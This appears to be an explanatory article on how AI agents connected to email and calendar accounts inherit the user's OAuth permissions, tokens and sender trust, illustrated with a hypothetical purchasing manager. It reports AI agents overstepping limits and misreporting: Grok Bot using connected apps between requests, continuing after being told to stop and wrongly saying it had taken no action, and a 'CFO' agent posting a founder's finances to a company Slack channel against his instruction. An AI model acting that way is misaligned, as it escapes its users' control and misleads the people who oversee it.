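# How AI agents inherit permissions and trust from connected email and calendar accounts

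## What does connecting an email account to an AI agent mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Connecting an email account to an agent means giving it permission to use that account. The agent can then search and read messages and, depending on the product and its settings, send new ones, delete old ones, and accept, move or cancel meetings. The account still belongs to the user, so mail the agent sends comes from the user's address under the user's name, and it may carry no sign that software wrote it.

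Programs such as phone mail apps and scheduling services have long had access to people's email and calendar accounts. A mail app sends a message when someone presses a button, and a forwarding rule forwards the messages that match it. An AI agent works out what to do from a request in ordinary language and from whatever it has just read, so its user can predict much less about what it will do with the access.

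Dana, a hypothetical purchasing manager at a kitchen cabinet maker, spends most of her day writing to suppliers. Her calendar holds the delivery slots that the warehouse plans around. Her employer uses Google Workspace, Google's suite for organisations, for email. Dana wants an AI assistant to sort the morning's messages, answer routine questions about orders and keep the delivery slots current, so she connects one to her work mailbox and calendar.

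### From the consent screen to the first email

In the assistant's settings, Dana picks Gmail and presses "Connect". Her browser opens a page run by Google, where she signs in, so the assistant never receives her password. Google then shows her a consent screen that names the application and lists the permissions it is requesting. OpenAI has ChatGPT users follow much the same steps. They sign in to the account that already has the information, review the permissions and complete the provider's authorisation.

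Since this is a work account, Dana's consent may not be enough. OpenAI explains to administrators that Google Workspace also checks whether the organisation trusts the application or has approved it for the permissions it requests. If the organisation has done neither, the connection can fail with an error.

When Dana presses "Allow", she makes an OAuth grant. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited use of an account at another service without sharing the password. The grant consists of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail or sending it. One scope can cover a lot. ChatGPT asks Gmail for gmail.modify, which, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included*, allows everything from reading to composing and sending mail, except permanently deleting it without first moving it to the trash. For the calendar,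 ChatGPT requests calendar.events, which also allows more than reading.

Microsoft divides its permissions more finely. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send separately, with further entries for mailboxes that other people share with the user. With either company, someone who only wants summaries can end up granting both read and send permissions on the same screen. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, evidently expects users to ask about this, because its *Use Google Workspace connectors* includes a note for those who notice that Google's screen mentions sending email. Whatever the scope, the agent can reach only what Dana's own account can reach.

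Google now sends Dana's browser back to the assistant with a one-time code, and the assistant's servers exchange the code for two tokens. A token is a string of characters that works as a credential, so a program that presents it gets the access Dana granted. The access token accompanies every request to Gmail or Calendar and typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the assistant uses it to get new access tokens without Dana being present. An assistant she connected in January can therefore still be reading her mail in March. In Microsoft's system, an application asks for a refresh token through a scope named offline_access, and OpenAI's Outlook apps request that scope for both mail and calendar.

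A language model produces text and cannot open a mailbox by itself. The software around it supplies a list of tools with a description of each. When the model writes a request to use one, with the details filled in, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. This exchange is called a tool call. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory entry for Claude's Gmail connector, lists 24 tools, including search_threads, get_thread, create_draft, reply, send_message and trash_message. Another, create_filter, sets up a rule that Gmail keeps applying to later mail.

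Suppose Dana types "answer the hinge supplier about the delivery". The model calls search_threads with the supplier's name, then get_thread to read the exchange, then reply with the text it has written. For each call, the software attaches the access token, and Gmail checks the token and acts on the request. If the model had called create_draft instead of reply, the text would have stayed in the drafts folder until Dana looked at it. The outcome depends on which tool the model calls and on any check the product places before sending.

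The maker of an assistant can write these tools separately for each mail service or use an MCP server. An MCP server offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, so any compatible agent can use them. Google opened one for Workspace to developers in May 2026, with tools for searching and drafting mail and for managing events (*New: Agent tools and security updates*, 2026). The server standardises the connection but adds no rights of its own. Google says its Workspace servers inherit "the same permissions and data governance controls as the user".

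### A wrong answer and a wrong action

In January the hinge supplier, an Italian firm, writes that Dana's next order will arrive on 03/04. The assistant reads this as 4 March, but in Italy it means 3 April.

Suppose Dana had only asked for a summary of the morning's mail, and the summary wrongly lists hinges for 4 March. She may notice that the date is implausibly early, or she may believe it and plan badly. Either way, the mistake affects anything else only if she acts on it, and she can easily check the supplier's original message.

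Now suppose Dana had told the assistant to deal with routine confirmations. It emails the supplier, "We confirm delivery on 4 March". The supplier takes this as a request to bring the order forward by a month, pushes back another customer's job and adds a charge for express freight. This is a wrong action, a mistake that changes something outside the conversation. The misreading is the same, and connecting the mailbox did not make the model worse at dates. But Dana cannot ignore an email she does not know about. By the time she finds out, the supplier has already rearranged its production schedule, and she has to put things right with them.

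Connecting the account lets the model's mistakes reach others without a person in between. The distinction between a wrong summary and a wrong action is still not perfectly sharp. If Dana trusts the bad summary and writes to the supplier herself, she ends up with the same freight bill, and plenty of wrong actions are trivial (a message under the wrong label takes her a minute to fix).

The email could do its damage because of what the assistant had inherited from Dana's account:

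- **Permissions:** Gmail sent the message because Dana's account may send mail and she had granted that power to the assistant.
- **Trust:** the supplier believed the message because it came from Dana's address, in a thread where she always writes.
- **Connectivity:** her mailbox and calendar link her to suppliers, colleagues and other systems, so one sentence turned into a changed schedule and an invoice.

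The consent screen lists only the permissions. Dana could not choose there whether the agent would also inherit her suppliers' trust in her and the way they respond to her emails.

### What the products could do in late 2026

Whether an assistant could have sent that email at all depended on the product, and for the best-known ones the answer changed during 2026.

For a long time, ChatGPT could write an email, but the user had to copy it into a mail program to send it. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced that users of the web version could send Gmail messages directly from ChatGPT, according to TheWinCentral. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a reviewer checked the text and clicked "Allow", and the email arrived seconds later, though ChatGPT failed to attach a file.

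ChatGPT has wider access in Outlook. If the Microsoft permissions and workspace settings allow it, ChatGPT can send plain-text mail from shared mailboxes and create, update, cancel or delete events on shared calendars. OpenAI added Apple's iCloud on 27 October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mention finding iCloud mail and updating calendar events, but not sending mail.

Users can choose when ChatGPT must ask before acting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review. These options do not change the OAuth grant, so ChatGPT keeps its permission to send email even when a user picks "Always ask".

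According to Anthropic's support page as of late November 2026, Claude can draft, send, reply to and forward messages in Gmail. In Google Calendar, it can create, change and delete events, edit the list of attendees and answer invitations. The connector's tool list matches this and also includes moving messages to the trash. In undated documentation, however, Anthropic states that Claude "reads and searches email only" and cannot create, send or modify messages. That description is most likely outdated, since 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* notes that the connector had existed for some time without the ability to send.

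By default, Claude asks before taking each of these actions. In what Anthropic calls Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Anthropic seems to have added this exception to the page recently, because it is not in the late October version. On organisation plans, owners decide whether members may let Claude take these actions without asking.

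A company's name is therefore a poor guide to what its assistant can do in a mailbox. Anthropic has two products for Outlook users. On 7 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, its Microsoft 365 connector gained the ability to send mail and manage events, once an organisation's administrators consent and switch it on. Its Outlook add-in, Claude for Outlook, only writes drafts. It puts the reply in the compose window with the recipients filled in, and Anthropic promises that every draft and calendar invitation "waits for you to click Send". If Dana had been an Outlook user with the add-in, she could have stopped the bad confirmation by reading the date before clicking Send.

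Google was more cautious with its own chatbot, at least in the middle of the year. When TechRadar's reviewer asked Gemini to send an email, it replied that it could not send messages directly but could help with a draft. Similarly, Google's description of its Workspace MCP servers gives creating drafts and scheduling meetings as the examples of what an agent can do.

The newest products are personal agents, which keep working after the user closes the chat. OpenAI launched its version, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a web browser, and that OpenAI's plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI advertises dots for tasks such as scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils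 "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. At first, only some of the more expensive plans included dots. By 2 December, OpenAI had extended them to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Anthropic opened a research preview of a comparable app, Claude Duet, on 21 October. According to Drag, a vendor of email software, the app works through the connectors on the user's Claude account and asks before sending anything. Agents from Sesame (2026), a smaller company, send mail with the user's approval and can create, update and delete calendar events.

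These agents stand out because they can start work before the user asks. OpenAI advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask", and since August, Plus and Pro subscribers to ordinary ChatGPT have also been able to set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives. For Dana, the supplier's email would trigger the assistant, perhaps while she is in a meeting. The task pauses if it reaches an action that needs her approval, but if she has set the account to "Allow all actions", the assistant may send the confirmation for 4 March to Italy before she is back at her desk.

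## Which powers does the agent receive, and for how long?

A consent screen lists scopes, but scopes are only one of four limits on what an agent can do with a connected account. Its effective permission, meaning what it can in fact do, is the overlap of all four:

*effective permission = the user's rights ∩ the granted scopes ∩ the available tools ∩ the organisation's policy*

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so an action is possible only if all four sets include it. Dana's assistant could confirm the hinge delivery with the supplier only because her account was allowed to send mail, she had granted a scope that covers sending, the assistant's maker had given the model a reply tool, and her employer had not switched sending off.

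According to Microsoft's developer documentation, when an app acts on behalf of a user, its privileges depend on both the permissions it has received and the user's own. The user's permissions include access to whatever other people have shared with them, directly or through a team, and they change over time. For example, if a Microsoft user connects an assistant in January with a scope for shared mail, and a colleague gives the user access to another mailbox in June, the assistant can read that mailbox too, without a new consent screen.

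Google and Microsoft check the user's rights and the scopes on their own servers at every request. The list of tools exists only in the assistant's software. An administrator can set limits in either place, for example by blocking an application in Google's admin console or turning off an action in the assistant's own settings. The location of a limit makes little difference as long as only the assistant's software uses the token. If someone else gets hold of the token, they can bypass the limits in that software.

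### Dana and the orders mailbox

Dana can also open a mailbox that she shares with two colleagues, where customers send their orders. Whether her assistant can open it depends on the mail service. In Google Workspace, she would typically open it through Gmail's delegation feature, which works in her browser. Gmail's programming interface generally rejects her token for another account's mailbox, so the connected assistant can't open the shared one. An agent that drives a web browser in which she has signed in can open whatever she can, because no scope limits a browser session.

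According to its reference page, the *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission in Graph, Microsoft's programming interface, lets an app create, read, update and delete any mail the user can access, including shared mail. It does not let the app send mail.

Suppose Dana's employer used Microsoft 365 instead. She may read and tidy the orders mailbox but isn't allowed to send from its address. She has granted the assistant the Mail.ReadWrite.Shared and Mail.Send permissions. The assistant has tools to read, draft, send and delete mail and to create mailbox rules, but her employer has turned off deletion in its settings.

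| Action | Dana's rights | Scopes | Tools | Policy | Can the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message in the orders mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message from Dana's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a reply from the orders address | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete an old order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Create a rule that forwards Dana's mail | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

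Before the assistant could reply from the orders address, Dana would have to obtain the right to send from it and grant the assistant a further permission, Mail.Send.Shared. The forwarding rule would require a permission for mailbox settings.

The formula's main weakness as a guide to what can go wrong is that it tests one action at a time. The assistant is allowed to read a customer's order in the shared mailbox and to send mail from Dana's address, so it can paste the order into an email to a supplier, although nobody decided that it should be able to.

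An agent connected to several accounts has the powers of all those connections together, and can read information through one and send it out through another. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent with read-only access to his bank accounts. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in a channel called "Exec-team" on his company's Slack, the workplace messaging service. Mac had connected Slack to one of his agents, and all of them turned out to share the same connections. The agent never exceeded its read-only access to the bank accounts. Afterwards, Mac disconnected everything.

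### The Gmail scopes

Google publishes a list of the Gmail scopes that an application can request. These are the ones that matter most for an assistant:

| Scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send mail | Google's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers only | No | No | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | Restricted |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | Sensitive |
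| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricted |

The https://mail.google.com/ scope allows everything gmail.modify does, plus permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Managing filters requires a separate scope, gmail.settings.basic, so an assistant with a tool like Claude's create_filter needs that one as well.

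Every Gmail scope that allows drafting also allows sending. Google describes gmail.compose as "Manage drafts and send emails", and a related scope for add-ons, the small programs that run inside Gmail, has nearly the same description. Dana therefore cannot permit an outside assistant to write drafts in Gmail without also permitting it to send them. An assistant that only writes drafts does so because its maker has not given the model a tool for sending, even though the token would allow it.

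This probably explains why Anthropic had to reassure users who noticed that Google's screen mentioned sending email. It also means that a company can update a drafting assistant to send email without having to show users another consent screen, because as far as Google is concerned, anyone who granted gmail.compose or gmail.modify has already agreed to sending.

Google classifies permission to read all of Dana's mail as restricted, and permission to send mail in her name as sensitive. An application that requests a restricted scope faces a stricter review than one that requests a sensitive scope, and must go through a security assessment if it stores or transmits the data on servers. This ranking is reasonable if the concern is confidentiality, because a program with only gmail.send cannot read any messages. But it is backwards for mistaken actions such as the confirmation of 4 March. An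 assistant with only gmail.readonly could have misread the date, but it could not have emailed the supplier.

For calendars, ChatGPT requests the calendar.events scope, which covers events on all the calendars Dana can use, not just her own. If the warehouse lets her edit its delivery calendar, her assistant can edit it too, even though it cannot open the orders mailbox in Gmail. Google has a narrower scope for events on calendars the user owns, but the application chooses which scope to request, and Dana can only accept or decline.

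### The Microsoft Graph permissions

Microsoft Graph has two kinds of permission. Delegated permissions let an app act on behalf of a signed-in user, and a personal assistant normally uses this kind. Application permissions let an app act as itself with no user present. Such an app may be able to open every mailbox in the organisation, because no user's rights limit it, unless an administrator restricts it.

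With delegated permissions, the token can allow an assistant to draft email but not send it. Mail.ReadWrite lets an app create drafts, but sending them requires Mail.Send. If an assistant's maker requests only Mail.ReadWrite, Microsoft's servers will refuse to send messages for it, whatever tools the model has. The maker again chooses which permissions to request, and OpenAI requests both for ChatGPT.

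Text can leave the mailbox even if the agent lacks Mail.Send. MailboxSettings.ReadWrite does not let an app send mail directly, but it does let the app create a rule that forwards messages. An app with Calendars.ReadWrite can create an event and invite outsiders, who receive the invitation with whatever description the agent has written. If Dana's assistant had put "Hinge delivery, 4 March" in an invitation to the supplier, the result might well have been the same freight bill.

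Microsoft also separates ordinary changes to mail from edits to the contents of messages that have been sent or received. *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.Shared* describes a permission that lets an app make such edits in the user's own mailbox and in shared ones. An assistant that files Dana's mail doesn't need it. An agent with this permission could rewrite the supplier's original email in her mailbox, leaving her without a reliable copy to check a summary against.

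Dana might not need anyone's approval to give an agent access to shared mail. According to its reference entry, Mail.ReadWrite.Shared does not require administrator consent. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a commercial MCP server, says the same of Calendars.ReadWrite.Shared. Users can connect their accounts without the IT department unless the organisation has disabled user consent. Heaton, who works for a technology advisory firm, believes that most Microsoft 365 setups do nothing to stop an employee from connecting an agent. This is a consultant's impression, not a survey finding, but it fits the documentation. If it is right, the policy term in the formula is often empty, because organisations that have never made a decision about agents have not restricted them.

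### Limits that no scope can express

A Gmail scope combines a kind of data with a kind of action, such as viewing messages or changing settings, but no scope limits access by date or recipient. Dana therefore can't restrict the assistant to reading the last six months of mail, although anything older is irrelevant to current orders, or to writing only to her 40 regular suppliers. With gmail.readonly, the assistant can open an eight-year-old email about her sick leave. With gmail.send, it can write to anyone, including competitors and large numbers of strangers, up to Gmail's general sending limits.

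Several of Google's add-on scopes grant access only while the add-on is running or while the user is interacting with it. Because the user has to be present, these scopes suit a button inside Gmail that summarises the open message, but not an assistant that works overnight or answers suppliers while Dana is in a meeting.

An assistant's developer can add the missing limits in its own software. A search tool can discard results older than six months, and a send tool can reject addresses that are not on an approved list. These checks work well against a model's ordinary mistakes because the model can reach the mailbox only through the tools. But they don't change the token, so any program that presents it can still read the old mail. Several designs for narrower grants try to put these limits in the credential itself.

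### Acting for Dana and acting as Dana

When an assistant uses Dana's access, the mail service may or may not be able to tell the two apart. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging one token for another, defines both cases. In *impersonation*, the program has the user's rights and is indistinguishable from the user to the service. In *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user.

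In a token exchange, a program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person whose rights it is requesting. It can add an actor token, which identifies the program itself. The server checks what it receives and returns a new token. If the new token names only the person, it is an impersonation token. A delegation token keeps the person as the subject and also names the program, in a field called "act", for actor.

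These fields can be nested. If Dana's assistant passes the job to a scheduling agent, the token can name the scheduling agent as the current actor and record the assistant inside that entry as the previous one. Under the standard, services base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information, so the record helps investigators afterwards but does not restrict access at the time of the request.

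Connecting an assistant to Gmail resembles delegation inside Google, although it does not normally involve a token exchange. The access token belongs to one user and one registered application. A Workspace administrator can check a log of which application called which function for which user, and Microsoft's audit records also include identifiers for both the application and the user. After the freight bill arrives, Dana's IT department can establish that the assistant sent the confirmation, not Dana on her phone.

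The supplier has no access to that log and sees the same address whether Dana or the assistant wrote the message. Google can treat this as delegation, but for the supplier, who has to decide whether to believe the message, it is effectively impersonation.

The log has gaps too. It identifies an application, which may be running several agents for the same user. If Shane Mac's agents all used one connection, his bank could see which service had requested his balance but probably not which agent. The log also doesn't show whether Dana requested the action or the agent started it by itself. If an agent works in a browser where Dana has signed in, the mail service may record only that Dana used a browser, perhaps from an unfamiliar address.

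### How long the access lasts

Access tokens are short-lived, but an agent can use a refresh token to get new ones. Google sets no general expiry date for the refresh tokens of published applications, though a token lapses if the application doesn't use it for six months. Microsoft's refresh tokens normally last 90 days, but each use brings a new one and restarts the 90 days. An assistant that checks email every morning will never reach either deadline.

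People who suspect that something is wrong with an account usually change the password. What that does to a connected agent depends on the provider and, at Google, on the scopes:

- **Google:** a password change cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes. A token for the calendar alone survives. If Dana connected the two separately, the assistant would lose her mail but could go on moving her delivery slots.
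- **Microsoft:** a password change does not cancel the refresh tokens of what OAuth calls confidential clients, meaning programs on a server that can keep a secret of their own. Many hosted assistants are of this type. Their tokens survive even when an administrator resets the password, and somebody has to revoke them separately.

Microsoft's rule makes some sense, because a company would not want all its scheduling and accounting tools to fail each time an employee changed their password. But Dana could easily believe that changing hers had locked the assistant out when it had not.

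Revocation is the reliable way to end the access. Dana can remove the assistant from the list of connected applications in her Google account, and Google then cancels its refresh token, though the change may take a little while to have full effect. In Microsoft's system, an access token the assistant already holds usually keeps working after revocation until it expires, commonly 60 to 90 minutes after Microsoft issued it. A "Disconnect" button in the assistant's own settings is less certain because, depending on how the maker built it, it may revoke the grant at Google or only make the assistant stop using the grant.

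Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages. A Gmail filter it created keeps sorting or deleting Dana's mail, because the filter now belongs to her mailbox and works without a token.

### What Grok Bot did between requests

A grant that lasts for months matters more if the agent uses it without being asked. In November 2026, Ido Hoorvitch of the security company NewCore reported that Grok Bot, a personal agent from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), also accesses connected apps between its users' requests.

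Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) describes automatic "turns" in which the agent processes its context, decides what to do and uses connected tools with the user's credentials. Hoorvitch found that these turns left no record in the chat and continued even after the bot was told to stop. When asked, the bot said it had taken no action. That was false but not necessarily a deliberate lie, since the model may have had no record of the turns to consult.

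SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes starting work without a prompt as one of the design's aims. New users see a short message that the bot keeps working while they are away and interacts with connected apps. Hoorvitch objects that this message quickly scrolls off the screen and doesn't ask for explicit consent. The documentation also mentions background check-ins, but not that they access connected apps.

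The company did not answer press enquiries. Its only visible response was a switch for "proactive messages", which appeared in the dashboard for managing the bots eight days after NewCore reported the behaviour to Grok Bot's support on 4 November. Team administrators can now turn the check-ins off, but the check-ins remain on by default.

NewCore is a security company and benefits from worry about agents. Its finding is still credible, because it describes how the product is meant to work and SpaceXAI responded by adding a way to turn it off. The finding is also milder than a headline about "unapproved actions" suggests, because the bot asks for permission before it changes anything in an app. According to SpaceXAI's *Use Grok Bot*, approval requests raised by background work expire after 30 minutes, and the bot then does not carry out the action.

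Reading mail without being asked can still do harm. It copies private material from the mailbox into the agent's context, where an outsider's message can also influence what the agent does next. If Dana used the bot, she couldn't tell from the chat that it had read her mail, because only the service's log would show it.

### After disconnecting: the case of Instinct

In August 2026, the product founder Claire Vo disconnected the AI assistant Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later, it still gave her a summary of her emails. Instinct's developer, Spear Street Technology, was testing it privately in San Francisco at the time.

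Accounts of the case differ on whether Instinct continued to access inboxes after users had revoked its access. The summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), which is labelled "AI generated", says it did, which would mean that either Google's revocation had failed or the company had kept a working token. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) reports that the Google connector was off, but Instinct had kept copies of Vo's emails to search later. The last stored email dated from before the disconnection, and the database explicitly does not treat continued access to her Gmail account as confirmed.

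The second version is more plausible, since it explains why the stored mail stopped where it did. If it is right, revocation worked as designed. Google stopped accepting the token, and no new mail reached the assistant. Vo still had reason to be alarmed, because she presumably wanted Instinct to keep none of her email. OAuth has no mechanism for that. Once an application has copied a message to its own servers, deleting the copy is up to the company that runs them.

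Captain Compliance, a privacy compliance firm, relays a report from the product designer Peter Yang that Instinct's assistant would not delete his Gmail records when he asked. According to Yang, the team later added a setting for deleting external data. This seems to have been the company's main response, and it is useful if users know they have to take this second step. Captain Compliance also doubts whether the company's claim to "perpetual and irrevocable" rights would be compatible with deletion rights under US state privacy laws if the company treated users' mail as training material that it may keep.

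To disconnect the assistant fully, Dana therefore has to revoke the grant at Google, which stops further access, and ask the assistant's maker to delete what it has already copied. It is slightly better to revoke the grant first, because an assistant that still has access can copy the mail again.

### When someone steals the tokens

A company that runs an assistant has to store a refresh token for every user who connects an account. An attacker who steals those tokens gets into the accounts without needing a password or passing the second sign-in check that many organisations rely on.

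Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, ran on companies' websites. Many customers had connected it to their records in Salesforce, a widely used system for managing customer data, and some had also connected it to email. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

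Email was a small part of the theft. On 9 August, the attackers used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in what Google described as a very small number of Workspace accounts. An investigation for Salesloft later found that the attackers had been in the company's GitHub account, where it stored its software, between March and June. From there they got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

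Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Google revoked the ones for the email integration. That ended the attackers' access through those tokens but, as with Instinct, could not recover what they had already copied. A similar but smaller theft in November 2025, through applications from the software company Gainsight, may have affected more than 200 Salesforce customers by Google's count.

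In the Drift case, the attackers sent their own requests straight to Salesforce and Google. The attack involved no mistake by an AI model, and it made no difference what Drift's software would have refused to do. In the formula, token theft removes the limits set by the available tools and by any policy that exists only in the assistant's settings. The thief is still limited by the user's rights, the scopes and whatever the mail service itself enforces. If Dana's employer had turned off deletion in her assistant's settings, a thief with the token could still delete her mail. If she had chosen a Gmail assistant that only writes drafts, the thief could still send email in her name.

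## Why do mail systems and recipients trust what the agent sends?

The confirmation of 4 March could cause trouble only if the hinge supplier's mail server accepted it and someone at the supplier believed it. The server checked the domain, the part of Dana's address after the @ sign. The supplier's production planner recognised Dana's name and the thread. The assistant inherited both kinds of trust by sending from her account.

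### How a mail server checks the sender

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the From field. The other works like the return address on an envelope, and the sending server gives it to the receiving server in a command called MAIL FROM. The original email protocol verified neither, so anyone could send mail under someone else's name. Mail services now use three standards to make this harder.

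SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, applies to the address on the envelope. Dana's employer uses the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server takes the domain from MAIL FROM, looks up that domain's list and checks whether the delivering server is on it.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server uses a private key to sign a message's body and selected header fields. The signature's "d" tag names the signing domain. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the DNS and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, the signed parts have not changed in transit and the signer had the domain's private key.

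SPF and DKIM alone don't protect the From field. A fraudster can register a domain, publish an SPF list for it, sign with its key and pass both checks while putting Dana's address in From. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) detects this by comparing the verified domains with the one in From.

The current DMARC standard is RFC 9989, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards organisation, published in May 2026. It replaced RFC 7489, an informational document from 2015, and RFC 9091, an experimental extension for domains such as .com under which separate organisations register their names. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, give a rule that comes down to this:

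*DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain aligns with From) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns with From)*

Two domains align if they fall under the same organisation's domain, so mail.cabinets.example aligns with cabinets.example. A domain owner can require an exact match, but nearly all owners find the looser rule sufficient.

The rule applies only if the domain owner has published a DMARC record. The owner can use that record to ask other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails. The receiving server still decides what to do, but the standard forbids it to reject a message solely because it failed, since genuine mail often fails after passing through a mailing list.

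### The confirmation passes every check

Google's servers deliver the assistant's reply as they would if Dana had pressed Send. This is an invented and much shortened version of what reaches the supplier, assuming that Dana's employer owns cabinets.example:

```
MAIL FROM: <dana@cabinets.example>

DKIM-Signature: v=1; ...; d=cabinets.example; ...
From: Dana <dana@cabinets.example>
To: orders@hinges.example
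Subject: Re: Hinge delivery 03/04

We confirm delivery on 4 March.
```

The supplier's server works through it as follows:

| Check | What the server compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The delivering server (Google's) with the list for cabinets.example | Pass |
| DKIM | The signature with the public key of cabinets.example | Pass |
| Alignment | The domains in MAIL FROM and "d" with the domain in From | Identical |
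| DMARC | Whether at least one passing domain aligns | Pass |

If an outsider forged Dana's address from another server, the message would fail SPF and DKIM checks, because that server is not on her employer's list and cannot sign with her employer's key. A legitimate company that sent mail in Dana's name from its own servers could also fail, unless her employer had set up SPF or DKIM for it. A connected assistant avoids this problem because Google sends its mail.

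This assumes that Dana's employer has configured the three standards correctly. If it hasn't, the assistant's mail will have the same delivery problems as Dana's own.

DMARC checks validate only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, according to Herr and Levine, so the supplier's server has not verified "dana". Google checked the assistant's token before it sent the message, but the supplier's server has to trust that it did. A pass also implies nothing about the message's value. Archebelle-Smith writes in *Email authentication*, an article for the mail provider Fastmail, that authentication confirms "domain identity, not intent". A scammer with a convincing look-alike domain can also pass.

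A personal signature from Dana would not necessarily help. S/MIME, an older standard, lets individual users sign their mail. DMARC's designers considered it but left it out, partly because distributing keys to users is cumbersome. Even with S/MIME, a valid signature would show only that someone or something with access to Dana's key had signed the message. If her mail service held the key and signed all her outgoing mail automatically, it would also sign any mistaken messages the assistant sent.

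Authentication also ties the assistant's behaviour to the employer's reputation. Receiving services can assess all mail from a domain that passes DMARC as a single stream. If Dana's assistant sent hundreds of unwanted messages, her colleagues' mail might start landing in spam folders, even though none of them had connected an agent.

### What the planner goes by

The planner at the hinge supplier probably doesn't know what DMARC is, but the message came from a familiar name, as a reply in a thread the supplier had started, and the planner is used to acting on Dana's emails about dates. Someone in Dana's own warehouse would have had another reason to believe it, because it came from an internal address.

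The assistant's mail looks genuine without any attempt to deceive. People who have learned to spot fraud look for a slightly wrong domain, implausible urgency or odd phrasing. The assistant writes from the right domain and can cite the right order number because it has read the thread. Checking the sender's address would only make a careful recipient more confident in the message.

Criminals exploit the same habits in business email compromise, a fraud in which they break into a company mailbox or imitate one. They may wait for a thread about an invoice and then reply with new bank details. Successful frauds show that a familiar sender and a plausible thread can be enough to make people transfer money, but they don't by themselves show how often recipients check first.

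In *FakeBehalf*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how one of these cues, an internal address, affects people's judgement. They asked 50 college students to play an assistant who processes a group leader's email. Each student judged five messages. The last was a phishing email that was the same for everyone except for the "delegate", the address that had supposedly sent it on the author's behalf.

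| Delegate shown | Students | Judged it genuine |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator at the recipient's own organisation | 18 | 9 |
| An address at another organisation | 10 | 3 |
| An address at the attacker's domain | 14 | 1 |
| None | 8 | 1 |

An internal address seems to have made the email more convincing, but the groups are small (9 of 18 versus 1 of 8). If showing the address made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in twelve. The comparison with the attacker's domain provides stronger evidence.

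The students also knew they were playing an anti-phishing game. They were wary enough that between 5 and 12 of the 50 rejected each of the three genuine emails. People at work are not usually looking for fakes, so they may well accept internal-looking mail more readily than the students did. The experiment can't show how much a known name or an existing thread adds to recipients' trust, because the students had no history with the senders.

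Ma and colleagues suggest that users who suspect a forgery reply to the email and check where the reply goes. This is sensible for a forged address but can fail with a connected agent. If the planner replied "Are you sure about 4 March?", the question would go to Dana's real mailbox, where the assistant might read it and confirm its own mistake, so the planner would do better to phone her.

The supplier may also have an assistant that reads its mail. Archebelle-Smith worries that such an assistant would act on a message despite details that might make a person suspicious, and so wants authentication to stop forgeries before they arrive. This argument about forgeries is reasonable, but it does not come from testing an assistant. Authentication also offers no protection against Dana's agent, because the agent's mail is authentic. Dana's agent and the supplier's assistant could agree on the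 wrong delivery date without either company noticing.

### Send As and Send on Behalf

Offices had to deal with mail sent by someone other than its apparent author long before AI. Email has had a Sender field for this purpose since the 1970s. The From field contains the author's name, and the Sender field contains the name of whoever sent the message, if that is someone else. According to IETF's *Re* (2017), a post on a standards mailing list, the two fields were distinguished specifically to handle a secretary replying to the boss's mail.

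Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, offers two rights for such cases. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains that recipients of a message sent with Send on Behalf can see who sent it and for whom. With Send As, they see only the apparent author. If Dana used Microsoft 365, she could give a colleague the right to send on her behalf, but only an administrator could grant Send As.

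| Who sends the message | From | Sender | What the supplier sees |
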